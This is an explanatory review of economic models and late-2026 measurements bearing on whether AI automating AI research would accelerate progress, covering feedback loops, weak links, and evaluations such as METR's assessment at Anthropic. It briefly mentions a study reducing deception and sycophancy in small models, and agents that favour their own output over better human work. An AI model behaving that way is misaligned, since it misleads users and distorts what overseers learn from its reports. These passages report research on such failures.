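Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated 1/β for three subfields of AI research from past progress. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9 (a β between about 0.5 and 0.8). If 1/β stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

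Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method, the steady-growth formula, in which 1/β is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both tripled each year, which makes 1/β equal to 1. Other published estimates of software progress give values above or below 1. The table shows the result for each estimate they list, with research effort still tripling each year.

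| Yearly growth in software efficiency | 1/β | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small systems) | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest systems) | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 0.5 |

Research effort is just as uncertain. If it only doubled each year, threefold progress would put 1/β at about 1.6. AI companies publish little about how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running their own AI systems, so outsiders cannot calculate research effort properly. The evidence suggests that β is probably lower for AI software than for the economy as a whole, but it does not show whether β is above or below 1.

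A β below 1 is also not enough while people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply 1/β by two other quantities, the effect of software efficiency on AI ability and the effect of AI ability on research effort. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A 1 percent gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If 1/β is 1, each additional point must raise research effort by about 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised effort by 9 percent since early 2025, based on engineers' own reports, which probably exaggerate the effect. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself over that period, though they think it is getting stronger.

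### Loops that run through the rest of the economy

AI can improve more than software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes three feedback loops and estimates the chance that each could sustain acceleration by itself.

| What AI improves | Chance that this loop is enough |
|---|---|
| Its own software | about 50% |
| The design of chips | about 65% |
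| The number of chips produced | about 80% |

These are judgements, supported by qualitative arguments. Their order follows from the equations above. Producing more chips is close to machines building machines, which accelerates growth even with a high β, while software does so only if it passes the strict test. Software is also the fastest of the three, because it doesn't require building factories.

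Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress can do so together. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, the effects of the software loop and the economic loops add up. If each 1 percent improvement in software led to a further 0.6 percent improvement directly, and to another 0.5 percent through hardware and data bought with the additional revenue, the total of 1.1 percent would exceed the initial 1 percent and progress would accelerate.

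*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for several research sectors that improve each other's tools. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. This result depends on AI doing every task in software research.

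Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how dramatic a software explosion would be, using the initial speed-up from automation, the value of 1/β and the distance to the physical limits of efficient computing. They estimate a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one. Some of the inputs are guesses, so the figure mostly reflects their own uncertainty.

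### Tasks that hold back the rest

If a job has three one-hour stages that must be done in sequence, a machine that does one stage instantly cuts the job from three hours to two. This raises output by half, which is the most that speeding up one stage can achieve.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. In their model, tasks that are hard to automate can limit growth, but growth can still explode if AI takes over all the tasks in both production and research. Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* and Epoch AI's GATE model of 2025 emphasize the possibility of explosive growth. Charles Jones has since emphasized the limits imposed by hard-to-automate tasks, which he calls the problem of weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he gives the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly,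 but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

The size of the problem depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens when machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs:

output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

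The job with three stages corresponds to σ = 0.5 and s = 1/3.

| Tasks with infinitely productive machines | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Work at a computer, one third of costs | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Almost everything, 95% of costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinitely good software would make the economy about 1 percent larger. However, the calculation covers only the production of goods with existing methods, so it leaves out anything AI might invent.

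They add invention in a simulation where machines gradually take over tasks in both research and production, with β at 3. If machines improve as they have in American private business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth is close to 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. In this version, weak links delay an explosion without preventing it.

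Population growth is still important in the slower version. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the whole loop in a number Φ (capital phi). When Φ is below 1,

long-run growth of income per person = Φ × n/(1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of population. For private business Φ is 0.95, and they assume that population grows by 1 percent a year forever, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year, approached very slowly. With population growth of 0.5 percent, it would be 9.5 percent. With a constant population, long-run growth would be zero, as in Charles Jones's earlier theory. Machines can replace births as the source of lasting growth only if Φ is at least 1. For the computer industry it is about 2.

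The historical measurements behind these numbers are shaky, and Jones and Tonetti call them preliminary. To gauge how quickly firms automated their work, they asked ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate when machines took over each. They calculate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that figure falls to 0.1.

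In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that hard tasks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Whether it will is an empirical question, and the record of tractors and typewriters provides little evidence about it. The hardest part of the objection to answer is that people want other people to do some tasks, such as running a kindergarten. These tasks could limit measured economic growth but would hardly slow research.

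### Experiments, training and time

AI researchers also need hardware for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its products. If experiments are a weak link, better software cannot sustain acceleration on fixed hardware. With σ at 0.5 and experiments making up half of research costs, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double research effort, so growth would jump once and then slow down.

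Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow along with the systems they are meant to improve. But researchers already predict the behaviour of large systems from small ones, and better prediction methods could make small experiments more informative. Data from AI companies could settle whether experiments have to grow, for example data from trials that give some teams more staff and others more computing power.

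Some improvements may also work only on large systems. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones, so better software might achieve little without more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues discuss another explanation, that companies have looked for methods suited to large systems because they expected to build them. If hardware stopped growing, companies would have reason to look for other methods.

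Training a leading system can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not by itself eliminate that wait. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the generation time, a term he borrows from population biology. He proves that if the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, no growth rate can produce a singularity, because only finitely many improvements fit into any finite period.

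A minimum time per generation prevents ability from becoming infinite in finite time, but still allows extremely fast growth. If each generation adds the square of its current ability, continuous improvement gives a hyperbola. With a fixed generation time of three months, ability starting at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after fifteen months. The minimum is therefore a stronger objection to a literal singularity than to a period of explosive growth. Long training runs would still slow the early generations, which matter most for anyone trying to react.

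### Copies that think alike

A million copies of the same AI system may have the same ideas and pursue the same dead ends. In the research equation, this means a low λ, which raises β, since β is (1 − φ)/λ. If φ is 1/3 and λ is 1, 1/β is 1.5, as in the accelerating case above. If duplication lowers λ to 0.5, 1/β drops to 0.75 and progress slows down.

The existing estimates of 1/β come mostly from human researchers, who differ in training and temperament. Ho and Whitfill's central values would fall below 1 only if λ were lower for AI than for people, by 17 percent at the bottom of their range and 47 percent at the top. Nobody has measured this difference. Developers can limit duplication by giving copies different instructions, data and methods, or by using better software to make each copy think faster instead of running more copies. Still, duplication may be the least studied of the serious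 objections, and an ordinary amount of it would be enough to change the answer.

### When easy improvements run out

In the equations, β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but it need not stay constant. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, its efficiency can at most double. And if half of all computing costs come from a process that AI cannot improve, perfecting everything else can at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which AI quickly exhausts one kind of improvement and progress then depends on another.

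The spurts could also be limited to a narrow field. AI systems learn fastest where they can check their own results, as in programming and mathematics. They might become far better at optimizing AI software without getting equally good at biology or management. Software progress would then accelerate without a similar acceleration in economic growth. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about data. A program can test a change to its own code in moments, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

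### Energy, money and permission

Kremer's equation lets machines replace land without limit, so a small land share makes growth explosive even if the amount of land is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between machines and energy is below 1, machines cannot replace energy without limit, and a fixed energy supply puts a ceiling on output. A ceiling a thousand times today's output would matter little for a long time, unlike one only twice as high as today's output, which would matter a great deal.

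Money may run short earlier, because the computation used to train AI systems has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while world output grows by about 3 percent. Spending on computers cannot keep growing as it has unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best reasons to doubt an acceleration.

Governments and local residents can also slow automated AI research. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of slowing the research, including limits on how much AI abilities may increase in a given period. Refusing building permits slows the feedback loops that need new hardware but has little effect on software that improves on existing machines. To slow software improvement, regulators would have to control what companies do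 in data centres they already own.

### What depends on the population record

Most of these results would hold even if Kremer were wrong about history. Machines that build machines raise the growth rate whether or not large prehistoric populations invented more than small ones. The software condition depends on the values of λ and φ for AI research, which can't be estimated from a million years of population data. Weak links limit growth regardless of what caused the industrial revolution.

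The research models share one assumption with Kremer's model, that more research effort produces more ideas. Modern research statistics are better evidence for this assumption than the population data, because they measure research effort directly.

The population record is essential only to the argument that AI would restore a past acceleration that ended when birth rates fell. If new crops, trade or better institutions caused most of that acceleration, AI might still accelerate growth, but there would be no historical precedent for it.

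The case for a feedback loop between machines and ideas can be stronger than the case for the historical loop between population and ideas, because land probably limits an industrial economy less than it limited a farming one.

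## Measurements of AI systems doing research

AI systems can take the place of additional researchers only if they add a lot of research effort and that effort produces new ideas. By late 2026 there were rough measurements of how many AI systems companies could run, how fast the systems were improving and what they did badly.

### Capacity to run AI agents

An AI agent is a program that works through a task of many steps by itself, such as writing and testing code. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates how many agents the world's AI chips could run. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are both faster and better suited to running agents. The estimate uses an index that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) introduced in *The Epoch Brief* because raw speed understates such improvements.

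At the recent growth rate of 2.1 percent a year, the number of American researchers would take 73 years to grow 4.6-fold.

The number of AI agents that chips can run does not translate directly into a number of human workers, however. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) define an agent as one continuously running session of a model. They calculate that the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027, if they ran the leading models day and night, could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If the same chips ran a more efficient model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they would match the hours of 8 billion employees. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the choice of model. It also compares only hours, although agents often work faster than people and the quality of their work varies.

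Not all of this capacity goes to research, either. The share that does seems to be rising quickly, at least at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that researchers' use of coding agents there has recently been doubling about every month. World capacity doubles only about every five and a half months. Like the share of people who do research, this share cannot rise forever, and paying customers want the same chips. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power soon if current trends continue, particularly for the long tasks that agents do.

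### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on results is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff and AI use.

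METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and depends on the method of analysis.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
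| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, even without this help, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raises that pace by two thirds. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

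Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, about when developers began building reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The cause of a speedup matters because a new method can evidently almost double the pace before AI systems do much of the research. METR's baseline starts at about the same time, so METR is comparing the past year with a period that was already fast.

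Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI systems improving their own successors.)

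Mowshowitz adds that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump, with progress otherwise as fast as before. The case for a continuing acceleration relies partly on unreleased models. Economic historians also struggle to tell a jump from a long acceleration, and here the record covers only about a year.

Even a lasting doubling of the pace would not show that AI research can sustain its own acceleration, because a jump in research effort speeds up progress for a while whatever the value of β. Estimating β requires knowing how the pace changes after the jump in research effort ends, or how much effort each further improvement takes.

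### How much effort the speed-up took

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates in three steps how much more labour Anthropic would need to double its pace. She does not estimate the crowding exponent, λ. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment.

1. AI systems improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If each normally supplies half of the progress and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
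2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers' time. She assumes that the two are equally important, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour then has to increase four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's result. If twelve times as much labour makes algorithms improve two to three times as fast, a 1 percent increase in labour speeds up progress by about 0.3 to 0.4 percent.

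That would be a low λ, but it could result from a shortage of computing power for experiments rather than from duplicated work. In Cotra's calculation, λ is effectively 1 if labour and experiments increase together.

The twelvefold figure could also be much too high. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), respondents reported that AI tools helped them finish tasks about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before.

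Controlled trials would be better evidence than such reports, but they are becoming harder to run. In early 2025, developers in a METR trial took 19 percent longer when they used AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up, but called its newer data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

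Another calculation uses the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers produce. METR (2026) calculates that this makes them about 2.8 times as productive if coding used to take half of their time. This assumes that each line is as useful as before and that more code can partly make up for less of other work. With 2.8 in place of 12, each additional 1 percent of labour yields 0.7 to 1.1 percent more progress. The available figures are therefore compatible with both severe crowding and almost none.

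Cotra also argues that making each researcher ten times faster is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because more people need more coordination. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people. If she is right, AI that speeds up existing researchers avoids some of the crowding that limits a larger population.

### Problems with answers that can be checked

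On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent. About 45 percent of the papers included computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

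Adding AI researchers helps most when there is a long list of separate problems. Copies of a model that work on different problems do not duplicate each other's work, so twice as many copies can attempt twice as many problems, until they run out of problems they can solve. This suggests a λ near 1 for such lists, but it is little evidence about the value of λ when a thousand copies work on one hard problem.

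In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study at Anthropic, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that AI can contribute original research effort, since the agents had to find the methods, not just carry them out. But the team chose failures it could measure, which lets an agent try many methods and keep the ones that work.

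### Choosing what to work on

Much research has no such score, so somebody has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing would do as well as that model about 3 percent of the time. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) reports that when she repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to 50 percent and a third scored below 50 percent. These results suggest that models' ability to judge proposals has not improved along with their ability to solve problems.

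Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its staff normally do and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

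These habits would lead copies of a model to duplicate each other's work, which means a low λ. But Epoch did not vary the number of copies, so its results do not measure crowding, though they show why it might occur.

Poor judgement also limits large groups. In the experiment with paper planes, groups that saw more planes gained little because they did not copy the best ones accurately. Similarly, a thousand AI proposals are of little use if nobody can pick out the good ones. Proof checkers and benchmark scores do this with little effort in mathematics and programming. In other fields, people have to evaluate the proposals, and the time this takes becomes the main constraint.

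Anthropic describes a similar gap in *When AI builds itself*. Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but does much worse at choosing goals. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

Epoch's results also give reason for caution about METR's estimate that the pace has doubled. The two strongest models Epoch tested, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index but were 17 percentage points apart on Epoch's own tasks. Models with similar scores on an index of well-specified tasks can therefore differ widely in practical ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities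 are also getting harder to measure.

### From AI companies to the wider economy

AI is spreading quickly through other sciences. Epoch AI reports that 25 percent of mathematics preprints (papers posted before publication) acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April. Only 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17 percent of preprints acknowledge using language models, often for reviewing literature, writing or coding. These figures measure how often researchers disclose using AI, not how much faster they make discoveries.

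AI has so far increased the amount of coding much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

This is roughly what one would expect if coding were one of three equal stages done in sequence, the others perhaps being deciding what to build and testing it. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would then raise output by 27 percent. Other explanations also fit. For instance, much of the additional code may have been of little value, or firms may not yet have reorganized their work. The finding is good evidence of a bottleneck somewhere between code and products, but it does not measure λ, because the additional activity was mostly programming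 and not a search for new ideas.

The economy as a whole shows no sign yet of a similar acceleration. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026) that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, when AI companies greatly expanded their capacity.

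The productivity figure is evidence against the view that AI has already set off explosive growth, but very weak evidence against the view that it is speeding up AI research. If software accounts for 2 percent of costs, as in Jones and Tonetti's calculation, making it 30 percent more productive would raise total output by about 0.6 percent. Spread over several years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, so it would be a poor measure of new ideas even if AI's effect on the economy were larger.
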